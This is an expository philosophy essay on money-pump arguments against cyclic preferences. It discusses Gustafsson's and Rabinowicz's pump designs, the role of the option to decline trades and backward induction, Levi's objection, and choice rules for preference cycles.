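# Money-pump arguments and the option to decline trades

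## Money pumps and three meanings of "forced"

A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational by showing how such a series would leave an agent with that pattern worse off. The usual target is cyclic preferences, which are strict preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. There are arguments of the same form against incomplete preferences, where the agent does not rank some pair of options at all, and against betting odds that break the laws of probability.

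Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to defend expected utility theory, the standard formal theory of rational choice, axiom by axiom. On this theory, a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects as if it had given every outcome a number (its utility) and averaged the numbers, weighted by probability. Gustafsson finds money pumps he regards as compelling for three of the theory's four basic axioms, and an argument that is almost a money pump for the fourth.

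An obvious reply to any money-pump argument is that the agent could decline the trades. Whether this reply works depends on what the argument assumes about refusal. The word "forced", which appears at several points in this literature, is ambiguous on this point. It can mean that the agent is unable to keep what it has, that its own preferences require it to trade, or that it never asked for the offers and cannot stop them from coming.

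### The dean and the three contracts

The first money-pump example appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955). The example, which came from Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, describes a man choosing between three academic jobs. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate in a dean's office holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Two more contracts are on the desk: B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

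The dean offers her C in place of A for $20, and she pays. He then offers B in place of C, and she pays another $20. Then he offers A in place of B, and she pays a third time. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

The 1955 original is a little different. Its Mr. S. deals with a "cynical department head" and pays $25 to move from C to B, then $25 more to move from B to A. He starts to walk away, well satisfied, but the department head calls him back with a third offer, and the story breaks off there. Nothing in the scene stops him from leaving. Davidson and colleagues are less troubled by the payments than by Mr. S.'s inability to choose rationally among the three jobs, since whichever he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show him paying for what he could have kept, and he traces the name "money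 pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

### Preferences, gaps and sourings

The notation X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, as the candidate strictly prefers contract A to contract B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ∼ Y, as most people are between two identical apples. If neither holds, there is a preferential gap, written X ∥ Y. Gustafsson's example is someone who finds an apple and an orange so different that they neither prefer one nor consider them equal.

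Preferential gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent might pick either option. They differ in what happens when one option gets slightly worse. A souring of X, written X−, is a version of X that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and the same in all others. For example, contract A with $20 missing from the candidate's purse is a souring of contract A. Bruising one of two identical apples settles the choice between them, but an agent who can't decide between an apple and an orange may still be unable to decide after the apple is bruised. Gustafsson defines the terms so that any souring breaks indifference, while a preferential gap survives at least some sourings.

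Gustafsson assumes that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, the agent also prefers some soured version of X, perhaps only slightly worse than X, to Y, so that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. The candidate, for example, prefers the full professorship to the associate one enough to pay $20 for it. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every money pump by preferring never to pay for anything.

Cyclic preferences can have sources other than vanity about titles. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount when she cannot taste a difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference has a decent reason behind it, which is partly why the argument has to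 be based on the structure of the preferences and not just on objections to their content.

### The offers as a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of every choice the agent might face, with a node for each choice and a branch for each thing it could do there. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, draw the standard money pump as a tree with three nodes, and they drop all the payments but the last as superfluous. Paying once for what one could have kept is enough for the argument, however small the sum. In the dean's office the tree comes to this, with A− standing for contract A less $20:

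| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C in exchange for A | She holds C and hears offer 2 | She keeps A, and the offers stop |
| 2. B in exchange for C | She holds B and hears offer 3 | She keeps C, and the offers stop |
| 3. A− in exchange for B | She ends with A− | She keeps B |

The agent's preferences must stay fixed throughout, and the agent must know the whole series of trades in advance. The second rule keeps the argument fair, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality.

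If the candidate treats each offer as the only choice she will ever make, she accepts all three and ends with A−, because she prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B. But she knows which offers are coming, so she can do better by backward induction, which means predicting her later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. At offer 3 she would take A− over B, so accepting offer 2 would leave her with A−, while refusing it would leave her with C. Since she prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to A−, a worse version of A, and so would refuse offer 2. Offer 1 is then a choice between C and A. She accepts it, declines offer 2, and ends with C, having paid nothing.

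The prediction about offer 3 relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the options still reachable from it. At offer 3 the candidate can have B or A−. She had A twenty minutes ago and could have kept it, but she can no longer get it back. By separability, she should choose as though she had never had that chance. People who believe in resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one's later preferences favour abandoning it, usually reject separability.

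### What "forced" can mean

In a variant of the story, the university has abolished the full professorship, so the candidate must hand back contract A and sign either B or C. This is compulsory exchange. She has no walk-away option, meaning no plan of declining every offer and keeping her starting holding. Losing A is poor evidence against her preferences, because a colleague with an orderly ranking would lose it too. It also doesn't make her a money pump in the sense defined at the outset, because she could never have kept A for free.

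Being forced to choose is a weaker requirement than being forced to trade, but the two can be confused. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) discusses an earlier paper in which Gustafsson removes the trades and has Mr. S. choose once from all three jobs. Gustafsson stipulates that "the agent is forced to choose an alternative". This rules out choosing nothing, but it does not by itself rule out choosing the job Mr. S. already has.

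Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step. In a non-forcing pump, no step is irrational, but at least one is not required. The candidate could push the contract back and nobody would stop her, but given what she prefers and what she expects to do later, that would be a mistake by her own standards. The trader need not be a villain, because all the pressure comes from the agent's own preferences. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) suggests picturing a kindly old ice-cream seller who wants his customers to have the flavour they like best and lets them name the fee, so long as they pay something.

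By this standard, the three offers in the table are not a forcing money pump, at least for an agent who looks ahead, because a candidate who reasons by backward induction must refuse the second offer.

An agent may also be forced to face the offers in the first place. Suppose the dean telephones the candidate every morning with a new proposal. She can turn down each one, and her preferences may or may not require her to accept, but she cannot stop the calls. Circumstances can therefore impose a sequence of offers on an agent who is free to refuse each one. An exchange can also be compulsory without any sequence, as when the university abolishes a job once.

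David Lewis treated two of these matters together in a sentence that Levy quotes. He was writing about Dutch books, sets of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own odds but together guarantee a loss. Lewis remarked that there are not many sneaky Dutchmen around, and that if you see one coming you can refuse to do business with him. The first point is about whether you will be offered the sequence of bets, the second is about whether you must deal once it is offered, and either could be true without the other. Lewis thought neither affected the real point, since an agent open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction, which is irrational even if no one ever exploits it.

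Gustafsson treats rarity similarly. He assumes that the relevant series of offers is possible, not that money pumps are likely or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. He also assumes a principle he calls Preferential Invulnerability: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. The rationale is that there is no such thing as rational luck, so a person cannot count as rational merely because the dean happens to be on holiday. "Force" here has the preference-driven sense. Whether anyone actually meets such a series of offers is an empirical question, and on this view the answer does not affect whether the preferences are irrational.

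### The walk-away plan

The central premise of the formal argument is what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability. A plan specifies what to choose at each node the agent could reach by following it, and a plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally. The principle then covers any case that meets four conditions:

1. X− is a souring of X.
2. The agent prefers X to X−.
3. Two plans, P and P−, are available. P leads to X and P− leads to X−, and P is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers.
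4. The agent knows what decision problem it faces.

In such a case, a rational agent does not follow P−, because it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. In the dean's office example, X is contract A, P is turning down the first offer, and P− is accepting all three.

The third condition matters for the word "forced" because it makes the walk-away option part of the definition of exploitation. Without that option, as in the case of the abolished professorship, the condition fails and the principle no longer applies. Gustafsson also specifies, in describing his money pumps, that every plan is available at every node. He says his argument against cyclic preferences relies on backward induction (at nodes the agent can reach without having chosen irrationally), Unexploitability, the margin in strict preferences, separability, the possibility of the series, and Preferential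 Invulnerability. He does not list compulsory exchange. So a critic who objects that the agent in a money pump is free to keep what it has is restating one of the argument's premises.

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a case against replacing the walking-away test with a simpler one, on which an agent is irrational if it ends up with less than some other plan would have given it. Someone offers an agent an endless series of rising cash sums. The agent may stop after any of them and keep the money, but if it accepts every one, it must hand everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it has passed up a larger sum that it could have had for certain. The agent therefore fails the simpler test whatever it does, even though its only preference is for more money over less, which nobody thinks irrational. It can easily pass the walking-away test, because it can stop at any point and be no worse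 off than when it began.

The candidate is free to refuse, so the argument has to show that she will pay anyway. It can't show this with the three offers in the table if she looks ahead. Dougherty notes that this reply from foresight assumes that an agent who declines the first trade keeps what it has. That is true in the table. But if the dean is going to call again tomorrow, refusing him today secures contract A only until then, and what the candidate ends up with depends on what she says tomorrow. She can refuse him again tomorrow, and the day after that. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz nonetheless describe a series of offers in which, they argue, an agent with cyclic preferences must pay at the first step, even though it has full foresight and can refuse every offer.

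## Pumps in which every trade can be declined

In the dean's office example, a refusal ends the offers, and the candidate loses money only if she treats each offer as the last. Decision theorists call this myopic choice. If she uses backward induction, she accepts C, declines B, and keeps all her money.

A candidate can look over the whole series of offers and still be pumped. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser, who surveys all the final outcomes, picks one she finds acceptable and starts towards it without asking whether she will follow through. Such a candidate might aim for B, taking C and then B and intending to stop there. But the dean then offers A− for B. She prefers A− to B and can no longer get A, so she pays. The candidate who escapes the pump does so because she predicts how she would answer the last offer.

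### The foresight objection

Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that an agent who foresees the later offers can stop the pump by turning one down, since he "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), shows that this objection holds for every pump of the standard design, however many options are in the cycle and however many rounds the exploiter has planned. As long as a refusal ends the offers, an agent who refuses the first one is certain to keep A, the option she started with. She would accept it only if she correctly predicted that she would end up with something she preferred to A, so she cannot finish with something she likes less.

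The dean could get round this by keeping his last offer secret, but then her loss would prove nothing, because a money-pump argument is supposed to show that the agent does badly by her own standards, given the information she has. Rabinowicz concludes that the agent must know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan. Gustafsson mentions a slightly different condition, from Briggs (2010), which requires the exploiter to behave as the agent expects.

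So the candidate has to know the whole plan, and knowing it lets her escape the standard pump. Rescuing the argument requires a series of offers that she cannot end with a single refusal.

### A dean who keeps calling

Rabinowicz found such a series in 1997 by changing one feature of the old one. His exploiter is persistent: if the agent turns an offer down, he makes the same offer again at the next stage. Suppose the dean will telephone the candidate on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and never again. If she holds A when he calls, he offers C. If she holds C he offers B, and if she holds B he offers A for $20. (Rabinowicz charges for every trade. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz keep only the payment for getting A back.) What she ends up with depends only on how many offers she accepts:

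| Offers accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

She can keep A by declining all three offers, and the dean will not stop her. But if she works backwards from Wednesday, she finds that she would accept at least one of them.

Wednesday's call is the last, so she will accept whatever the dean offers, because it is always something she prefers to what she has.

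If she took C on Monday, then on Tuesday she can accept B, which she will exchange for A− on Wednesday, or keep C, which she will exchange for B on Wednesday. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts. If she refused on Monday and still holds A, then accepting C on Tuesday will lead to B on Wednesday, and refusing again will lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts here too.

If she accepts on Monday, she will accept twice more and end with A−. If she refuses, she will accept on Tuesday and Wednesday and end with B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts. By Wednesday evening she has paid $20 for a contract she already had on Monday morning.

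Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, provided the small payments never reverse the agent's preferences. At each stage she expects to accept all the later offers, so refusing now means making one trade fewer in total, which always leaves her with something she likes less. Schick's advice to reject the offer no longer helps, because one rejection does not get her A. She also never chooses between more than two options at a time, so it doesn't matter whether she could choose sensibly if the dean offered all three contracts at once.

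However, the forecast for Tuesday is open to question. According to backward induction, it is irrational to refuse on Monday, so the candidate would still have A on Tuesday only if she had already acted irrationally. In that case, it is not obvious why she should expect to choose well after that.

Gustafsson shows that the candidate's forecast of her own later choices can keep her from paying. Suppose she thinks that if she took C on Monday, she would keep it, turning down B on both remaining days even though she prefers B. If she refused on Monday, she would accept the next two offers and end with B. Monday's choice is then between C and B, so she should refuse, and she ends with B without paying anything. Her forecast is consistent, because the only irrational choices in it come after she accepts on Monday, and given the forecast, accepting on Monday is irrational. To rule out this forecast,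 one would have to claim that rationality requires her to trust herself to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

Rabinowicz had an answer to this kind of worry in 2000. In a short series, an agent who starts out confident in her own rationality can put a lapse down to an isolated mistake. Dougherty objects that this covers only agents who are that confident, and that two irrational refusals in a row would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence. (He also accuses Rabinowicz of a slip in claiming that the worry does not arise for the short pump. But the sentence he quotes is about the older pump, in which a refusal ends the offers, and there it is true.)

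### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and letting an acceptance end the series. In their Upfront Money Pump, the dean begins by inviting the candidate to pay him $20 for nothing:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | She ends with A−, and the offers stop | She keeps A and hears offer 2 |
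| 2. B in exchange for A | She ends with B, and the offers stop | She keeps A and hears offer 3 |
| 3. C in exchange for A | She ends with C | She ends with A |

At offer 3 she would take C, which she prefers to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and she would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between A− now and B later, so she takes A−, paying at the first opportunity and never receiving the other two offers.

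Someone who prefers A to A− would refuse offer 1 if it were the only offer. The candidate accepts it because she knows that if she keeps A, she will soon trade it for B, which she likes less than A−. In effect, she pays $20 to protect herself from her own next choice, although she could have kept A for free by refusing three times.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem BI-terminating if, at every node, the move that backward induction recommends is final, with no further choices after it. The Upfront Money Pump has this property and the repeated-offers pump does not. Because of it, they can defend the result without saying anything about how the candidate would behave after an irrational choice. They assume only that at any point she can reach without having chosen irrationally, she is still rational, and still trusts herself to choose rationally at other such points. The argument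 then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose she could rationally refuse both offer 1 and offer 2. She would then reach offer 3 without having done anything irrational, and she would take C. Knowing this at offer 2, she would be choosing between B and C, so it would be irrational to refuse B. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose she could rationally refuse offer 1. She would then reach offer 2 without having done anything irrational, and by the previous step she would take B there. Knowing this at offer 1, she would be choosing between A− and B, so it would be irrational to refuse A−. This is another contradiction.
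3. So it is irrational to refuse offer 1.

Once the argument has shown that refusing offer 1 is irrational, the agent can reach offer 2 only through an irrational choice, and the assumptions no longer guarantee that she would take B there. So paying may be irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that one can consistently suppose that paying is rational, and that it obviously is if she expects, as she well might, that she would take B at offer 2. Gustafsson's later version relies instead on the general principle that if rationality forbids an act, it requires an agent not to do it. Since refusing is forbidden, she must accept.

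This makes the Upfront Money Pump a forcing money pump on quite weak assumptions. The candidate can refuse every offer, but given her preferences, rationality requires her to pay. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz try a similar proof for the repeated-offers pump, but it fails. To show that refusing on Monday is irrational, they would have to know what she would do if she accepted. But they haven't ruled out that accepting is itself irrational, and if it is, their assumptions don't determine what she would do next.

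Rabinowicz's earlier design in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) came close to this result. In the dean's office example, the dean offers the candidate B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, where A+ is contract A with a small bonus. Any refusal ends the series. The candidate prefers C even to A+, so she would stop at C. Foreseeing this, she would stop at B, and foreseeing that, she refuses the first trade and keeps A. She loses the bonus by declining, since accepting all three trades would have given her A+ without her paying anything. But nobody has exploited her, because she still has what she came with. For some years afterwards, Rabinowicz believed that outright exploitation required stronger assumptions about trust, but the Upfront Money Pump showed that it did not.

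Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, present a pump with similarly weak assumptions about trust for agents whose preferences are not cyclic. They discuss people who would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black than on an urn whose mixture they do not know, whichever colour they are betting on. Suppose such a person can find out whether the balls drawn from the two urns match. If they match, a red ticket on one urn pays exactly when a red ticket on the other does, and likewise for black, so she has no reason to prefer either urn. If they differ, a red ticket on either urn pays exactly when a black ticket on the other does, so she cannot go on preferring the known urn for both colours. She can therefore tell in advance that, for at least one colour, her preference will disappear or reverse whatever she learns.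 Elga and Gustafsson argue that this exposes her to a money pump, and they do not assume that she expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. An earlier result by Seidenfeld (1988) relied on a stronger form of backward induction.

### The million-dollar version

The upfront design works for a cycle of any length. The exploiter first invites the agent to pay to keep what she has, then offers her the other options in order, starting with the one just below it in the cycle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show that this design can cost the agent far more than $20.

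The Ruinous Upfront Money Pump offers an agent A, B and C in a repeating cycle, with each offer one cent cheaper than the one before. The first offer is A for $1,000,000.02, and the last three are A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. An agent who refused all of the little over a hundred million offers would keep A for free.

At the last offer, the candidate prefers C for one cent to A for free. At the offer before, she prefers B for two cents to C for one. Each step back adds a cent and moves one place round the cycle. At the first offer, she chooses between A for $1,000,000.02 and B for $1,000,000.01. She prefers A, so she pays. She never compares paying a million dollars for A with having A for free, because she never expects to end up with A for free.

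This assumes that for any two neighbouring options in the cycle, she would pay one cent more for the one she prefers, however much she is already paying. Few people would do that for a job title. If the candidate were willing to pay only about $500, she would decline all the more expensive offers and lose about $500. The argument against cyclic preferences does not depend on the larger loss, though, because Gustafsson, following Schick, treats the exploitation, not the size of the loss, as the sign of irrationality.

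### Three pints of ice cream

Dougherty's "deluxe" pump of 2014 is an earlier attempt to do without backward induction. He designed it as an answer to the agent who sees the loss coming and refuses to trade at all. His customer, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she starts with a pint of each. The seller will make her three offers, whatever she says to any of them:

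- a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee
- a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry
- a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate

If she accepts all three, she has a pint of each flavour again and has paid the fee. There are eight ways the afternoon could go:

| Her later answers | If she accepts the strawberry | If she refuses the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts chocolate, accepts vanilla | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
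| Accepts chocolate, refuses vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Refuses chocolate, accepts vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses chocolate, refuses vanilla | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives Jones an extra pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and the fee, and she prefers that. So it is better for her to accept the strawberry whatever she does afterwards, and the same reasoning, called dominance reasoning, applies to the other two offers. Jones does not have to predict her later choices or trust herself to make them well.

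Jones prefers the walk-away outcome, in the bottom right cell of the table, to the top left cell, where she ends up. Refusing the strawberry only moves her across whichever row she is in, so it cannot take her from the top left cell to the bottom right.

Dougherty points out two limits to the argument. First, it assumes that Jones ranks single pints the same way however much ice cream she already has, so it does not apply to a customer whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but orderly when she has two or more. Second, it does not apply to cyclic preferences over things that cannot be divided into units. These seem to include the candidate's preferences over jobs, since she can take only one.

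The other limit is that reading across a row makes sense only if Jones's answer to the strawberry offer has no effect on her later answers. If refusing it would cause her to refuse everything, and accepting it would cause her to accept everything, she would be choosing between the bottom right cell and the top left cell, and she should refuse. Dougherty thinks one can rule this out by assuming that her choices do not change her preferences, and that she makes each choice solely on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that a choice could still make her irrational later, and that an irrational agent might turn down a trade just because she prefers to accept it.

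They also criticise a pump by John Cantwell that avoids backward induction in another way. The candidate opens one of three doors. Behind the first she can have A− or B, behind the second B− or C, and behind the third C− or A, where B− and C− are slightly soured versions of B and C. Whichever door she opens, she picks the soured option, though she could have had the unsoured version behind another door. But if she arrived with A and leaves with C−, she has something she prefers to A. She could have had C instead of C−, but she did not start with C, so she has not ended up with a worse version of something she could have kept, and it is hard to say who has exploited her.

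### Could she have kept A?

Nothing forces the candidate to accept any offer in the repeated-offers and upfront pumps, but Isaac Levi argued in 2002 that this does not make her irrational for paying. Rabinowicz sets out Levi's objection in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* (2006). On Monday the candidate can refuse Monday's offer, but she cannot refuse Tuesday's offer until Tuesday. As Levi puts it, the agent "can only predict what he will do". She therefore cannot choose at any one time to refuse everything, and she never passes over a better option that is open to her. Levi contrasts her with someone who faces a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once, and who could refuse them all in a single decision. On his view, the candidate's payments are like a tax on cyclic preferences, and it is not irrational to be liable to a tax.

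Levi was writing about the repeated-offers pump, but the objection applies equally to the upfront one. At offer 1, the candidate can guarantee A− by paying, but she cannot guarantee A, because that would require refusing B and C later, and she cannot bind herself now to do so. In the usual terminology, A is not securable at the first node.

Gustafsson accepts much of this, agreeing that paying the $20 seems rational given the candidate's preferences. But he is arguing against the preferences themselves. Citing Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), he replies that she cannot secure A because her preferences are cyclic.

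We can test this reply by imagining a colleague in her position who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. (The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a similar comparison as an exercise.) The dean makes him the same three offers. He has no more control over his later choices than she has and can only predict them, but this does him no harm. He predicts that he would refuse C at the end and would therefore refuse B before it, so he declines to pay and keeps A.

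The comparison supports Gustafsson's claim about where the loss comes from, but it does not refute Levi, who already held that the tax falls on people with cyclic preferences. They disagree about whether being liable to the tax is irrational, which depends on what it means to say that the candidate could have kept A for free. The Principle of Unexploitability requires only that she is able to follow the plan of refusing each offer as it comes. Levi thinks she can be faulted only for passing over something she could have settled on there and then. Someone who shares his view will reject the principle, and the pump alone gives them no reason to change their mind.

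Rabinowicz designed the pump that Levi was attacking, but he does not think it proves cyclic preferences irrational either. He points out that the agent can be given the missing option. Suppose the candidate could decide on Monday how to answer all the week's calls, but decides call by call instead. She can now refuse everything, just as the person who faces all the bets at once can, and she still pays. In his view both of them lose because they decide piecemeal, and such arguments show at most that if people want to make their decisions one by one without losing money, they had better not have cyclic preferences. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, is also reluctant to blame the agent. He says that a capacity for resolute choice would save her, but that lacking it is a misfortune and not a fault.

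In his 2000 paper, Rabinowicz compares such an agent to a married couple who own things in common. Suppose they own x. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, but her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter gives the wife y in exchange for x, then gives the husband z for y, and then gives the wife x for z, charging a small amount each time. The couple have paid to get back what they had, although neither has cyclic preferences or has chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz thinks one person making decisions at different times can be in much the same position. He thinks unity over time is desirable for a person, as unity is for a couple, but that rationality does not require it.

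The comparison is less convincing for the candidate than it might be for other people, because the husband and wife want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences on Monday and Wednesday, and on Wednesday she knows all her earlier choices. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar defence, which compares the victim of a money pump to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The players fail to cooperate because their preferences differ, but one would expect a single person whose preferences never change to be able to cooperate with herself.

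## One choice from three options, with the current holding among them

Levi's objection, that the candidate never has a chance to settle on A for good, depends on the offers coming one at a time. Gustafsson's 2013 argument avoids this objection because the candidate chooses only once. The dean lays all three contracts on the desk and the candidate signs one. She makes no trades, pays no fee, and has no later offers to foresee.

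The candidate prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Gustafsson appeals to a principle of non-dominated choice, on which it is irrational to take an option when you prefer another that is available. The candidate violates this principle whatever she signs. Gustafsson therefore dismisses two standard replies to the money pump, that the agent could stop trading once she sees where the trades are leading and that she could plan in advance which ones to accept. Both replies require a sequence of choices, and his argument involves only one. In his later book, he refers readers to a 1964 paper by Gordon Tullock for the same argument.

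The 2013 paper uses the word "force" in two senses. The stipulation that Levy quotes, that the agent is "forced to choose an alternative", describes the situation and would hold for anyone in the dean's office. But in a passage quoted by Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Gustafsson also writes that the offer will "force Mr. S to choose an alternative over which another is preferred". This depends on Mr. S's preferences, since a colleague who ranked the jobs in the order A, B, C would choose A and prefer no other job to it.

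If the candidate already holds A, the stipulation barely restricts her, since keeping A counts as choosing it. It excludes only a fourth outcome, such as having no job. Adding that outcome would help her if she preferred it to all three jobs, because she could then take it and be satisfied, but not if she preferred every job to having none.

Keeping A does not help her either, because C is also available and she prefers it to A. When the dean offered trades, she could have avoided losing $20 by declining them all. In this choice she has no loss to avoid, and the objection is that she would be dissatisfied with A itself.

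### Rules for choosing from a cycle

The principle Gustafsson used in 2013 corresponds to what his book calls the Maximization Rule: you may choose an option if and only if you prefer no other available option to it. This works well for most preferences. In an orderly ranking, you may choose the top option, or any of the options that tie for the top. The rule also works for preferential gaps, since someone who can't rank an apple against an orange may take either. But if the only options are A, B and C, the rule doesn't permit the candidate to choose any of them.

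Suppose the dean adds a fourth sheet to the desk, A−, which is contract A with a $20 fee. As before, she prefers A to A−, A− to B, and C to both A and A−. Gustafsson uses these four options to compare the Maximization Rule with the more lenient Uncovered-Choice Rule, which he takes from Thomas Schwartz. The Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids an option X only if some available option Y covers it, meaning that she prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything she prefers X to.

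| Option | What she likes less | What she likes more | Maximization Rule | Uncovered-Choice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | Forbidden | Permitted |
| A− | B | A, C | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B | C | A, A− | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C | A, A− | B | Forbidden | Permitted |

Only C could cover A, because it is the only option she prefers to A. But C fails the second test, because she prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B. B is not covered, because she prefers it to C and does not prefer either A or A− to C. C is not covered, because she prefers it to A and does not prefer B to A. A covers A−, because the only option she likes less than A− is B, and she prefers A to B as well. So the rule lets her take any of the three jobs, and stops her only from paying for a job she could have had without the fee.

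An earlier lenient rule of Schwartz's does worse. It tells the agent to find the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it, and then to choose anything in the group. A group that contains A must also contain C, which she prefers to A. It must then contain B, which she prefers to C, and A−, which she prefers to B. Starting from any other option leads to the same four. The rule would therefore allow her to choose A− even when she could have A at no charge.

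Under the Maximization Rule, the candidate has no rational choice. Under the more lenient Uncovered-Choice Rule, keeping A is one of her rational choices, even though she would rather have C. Someone who accepts the lenient rule can therefore admit that she will prefer another option whatever she chooses, but deny that this makes her choice irrational.

For such a person, the trades are necessary after all. The Uncovered-Choice Rule never lets the candidate take A− in a single choice. But the naive chooser who aimed for B and ended up with A− in the dean's original series of offers could have been following this rule. It permits her to aim for B, and by the time the dean offers A−, the option that covered A− is no longer available.

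### Maurice's holiday

Each of the candidate's preferences is about a pair of jobs, and Levy asks what these preferences imply about a choice from three. Gustafsson had considered a related worry, which comes from Kenneth Arrow's restriction of preference to choices between two options. If preferences are only about pairs, we can't tell from them what Mr. S. would do with three. Gustafsson replied that we don't need to know, because Mr. S. has to choose something, and whatever he chooses, he will prefer something else. Levy thinks this misses the problem, because having to choose doesn't guarantee that Mr. S. chooses badly. To call the choice bad, Gustafsson has to judge it by preferences between pairs, and it is not obvious that those preferences still apply when three options are open.

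Levy's example is Maurice, a traveller invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Alps, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would seem cowardly. He doesn't mind turning down the mountains for Rome, because that seems cultured.

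These preferences are cyclic, but Maurice can easily choose Rome when someone offers him all three options. He would prefer to stay at home if Rome were the only alternative, but when the mountains are also on offer, staying at home would look cowardly. Levy thinks it is very common for preferences to vary with context like this.

He also suggests, less convincingly, that an agent could pick one of the three options at random. A lottery might settle which contract the candidate signs, but it would not stop her from preferring another one. It helps only if Levy is right that her preferences between pairs do not carry over to a choice among all three.

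According to Levy, Gustafsson's argument relies on the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, on which if you ever choose x rather than y, you never choose y when x is available. A weaker condition, often called Sen's property α, would be enough. It requires that if you would choose an option from a menu, you would still choose it after other options were removed. The candidate violates this condition whichever of the three contracts she would sign. If she would sign A when all three are available, she should still sign A after the dean takes B away, but she would sign C instead. If she would sign B, she would switch to A if the dean removed C, and if she would sign C, she would switch to B if he removed A.

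Maurice violates it too. He picks Rome from the full list, and stays at home if mountaineering is removed. But he has a reason. Staying at home isn't cowardly when mountaineering isn't an option.

Not every cycle can be excused in this way. Gustafsson describes a dedicated democrat who prefers one option to another whenever a majority of people do. A third of the people rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the democrat's preferences are cyclic. Whichever of the three options she picks, there is another that two thirds of the people prefer. Adding a third option doesn't change anybody's ranking of the other two, so she has no equivalent of Maurice's excuse. The candidate seems to have none either, because she prefers C to A for the extra $1,000 it pays,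 and it still pays $1,000 more when B is available.

### How finely to divide the options

Another response to Maurice's case is that he never had cyclic preferences. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward, so it is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He prefers the harmless kind of staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the cowardly kind of staying at home. This ranking of four options has no cycle, so no money-pump argument applies to it.

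But anyone could say this. The candidate could claim that having C when she could have had A is a different option from having C when she could have had B, and her cycle would disappear too. As Broome pointed out, if every apparent cycle can be explained away like this, the requirement not to have cyclic preferences is empty, because nobody could violate it. So there must be some limit on how finely an agent may divide her options.

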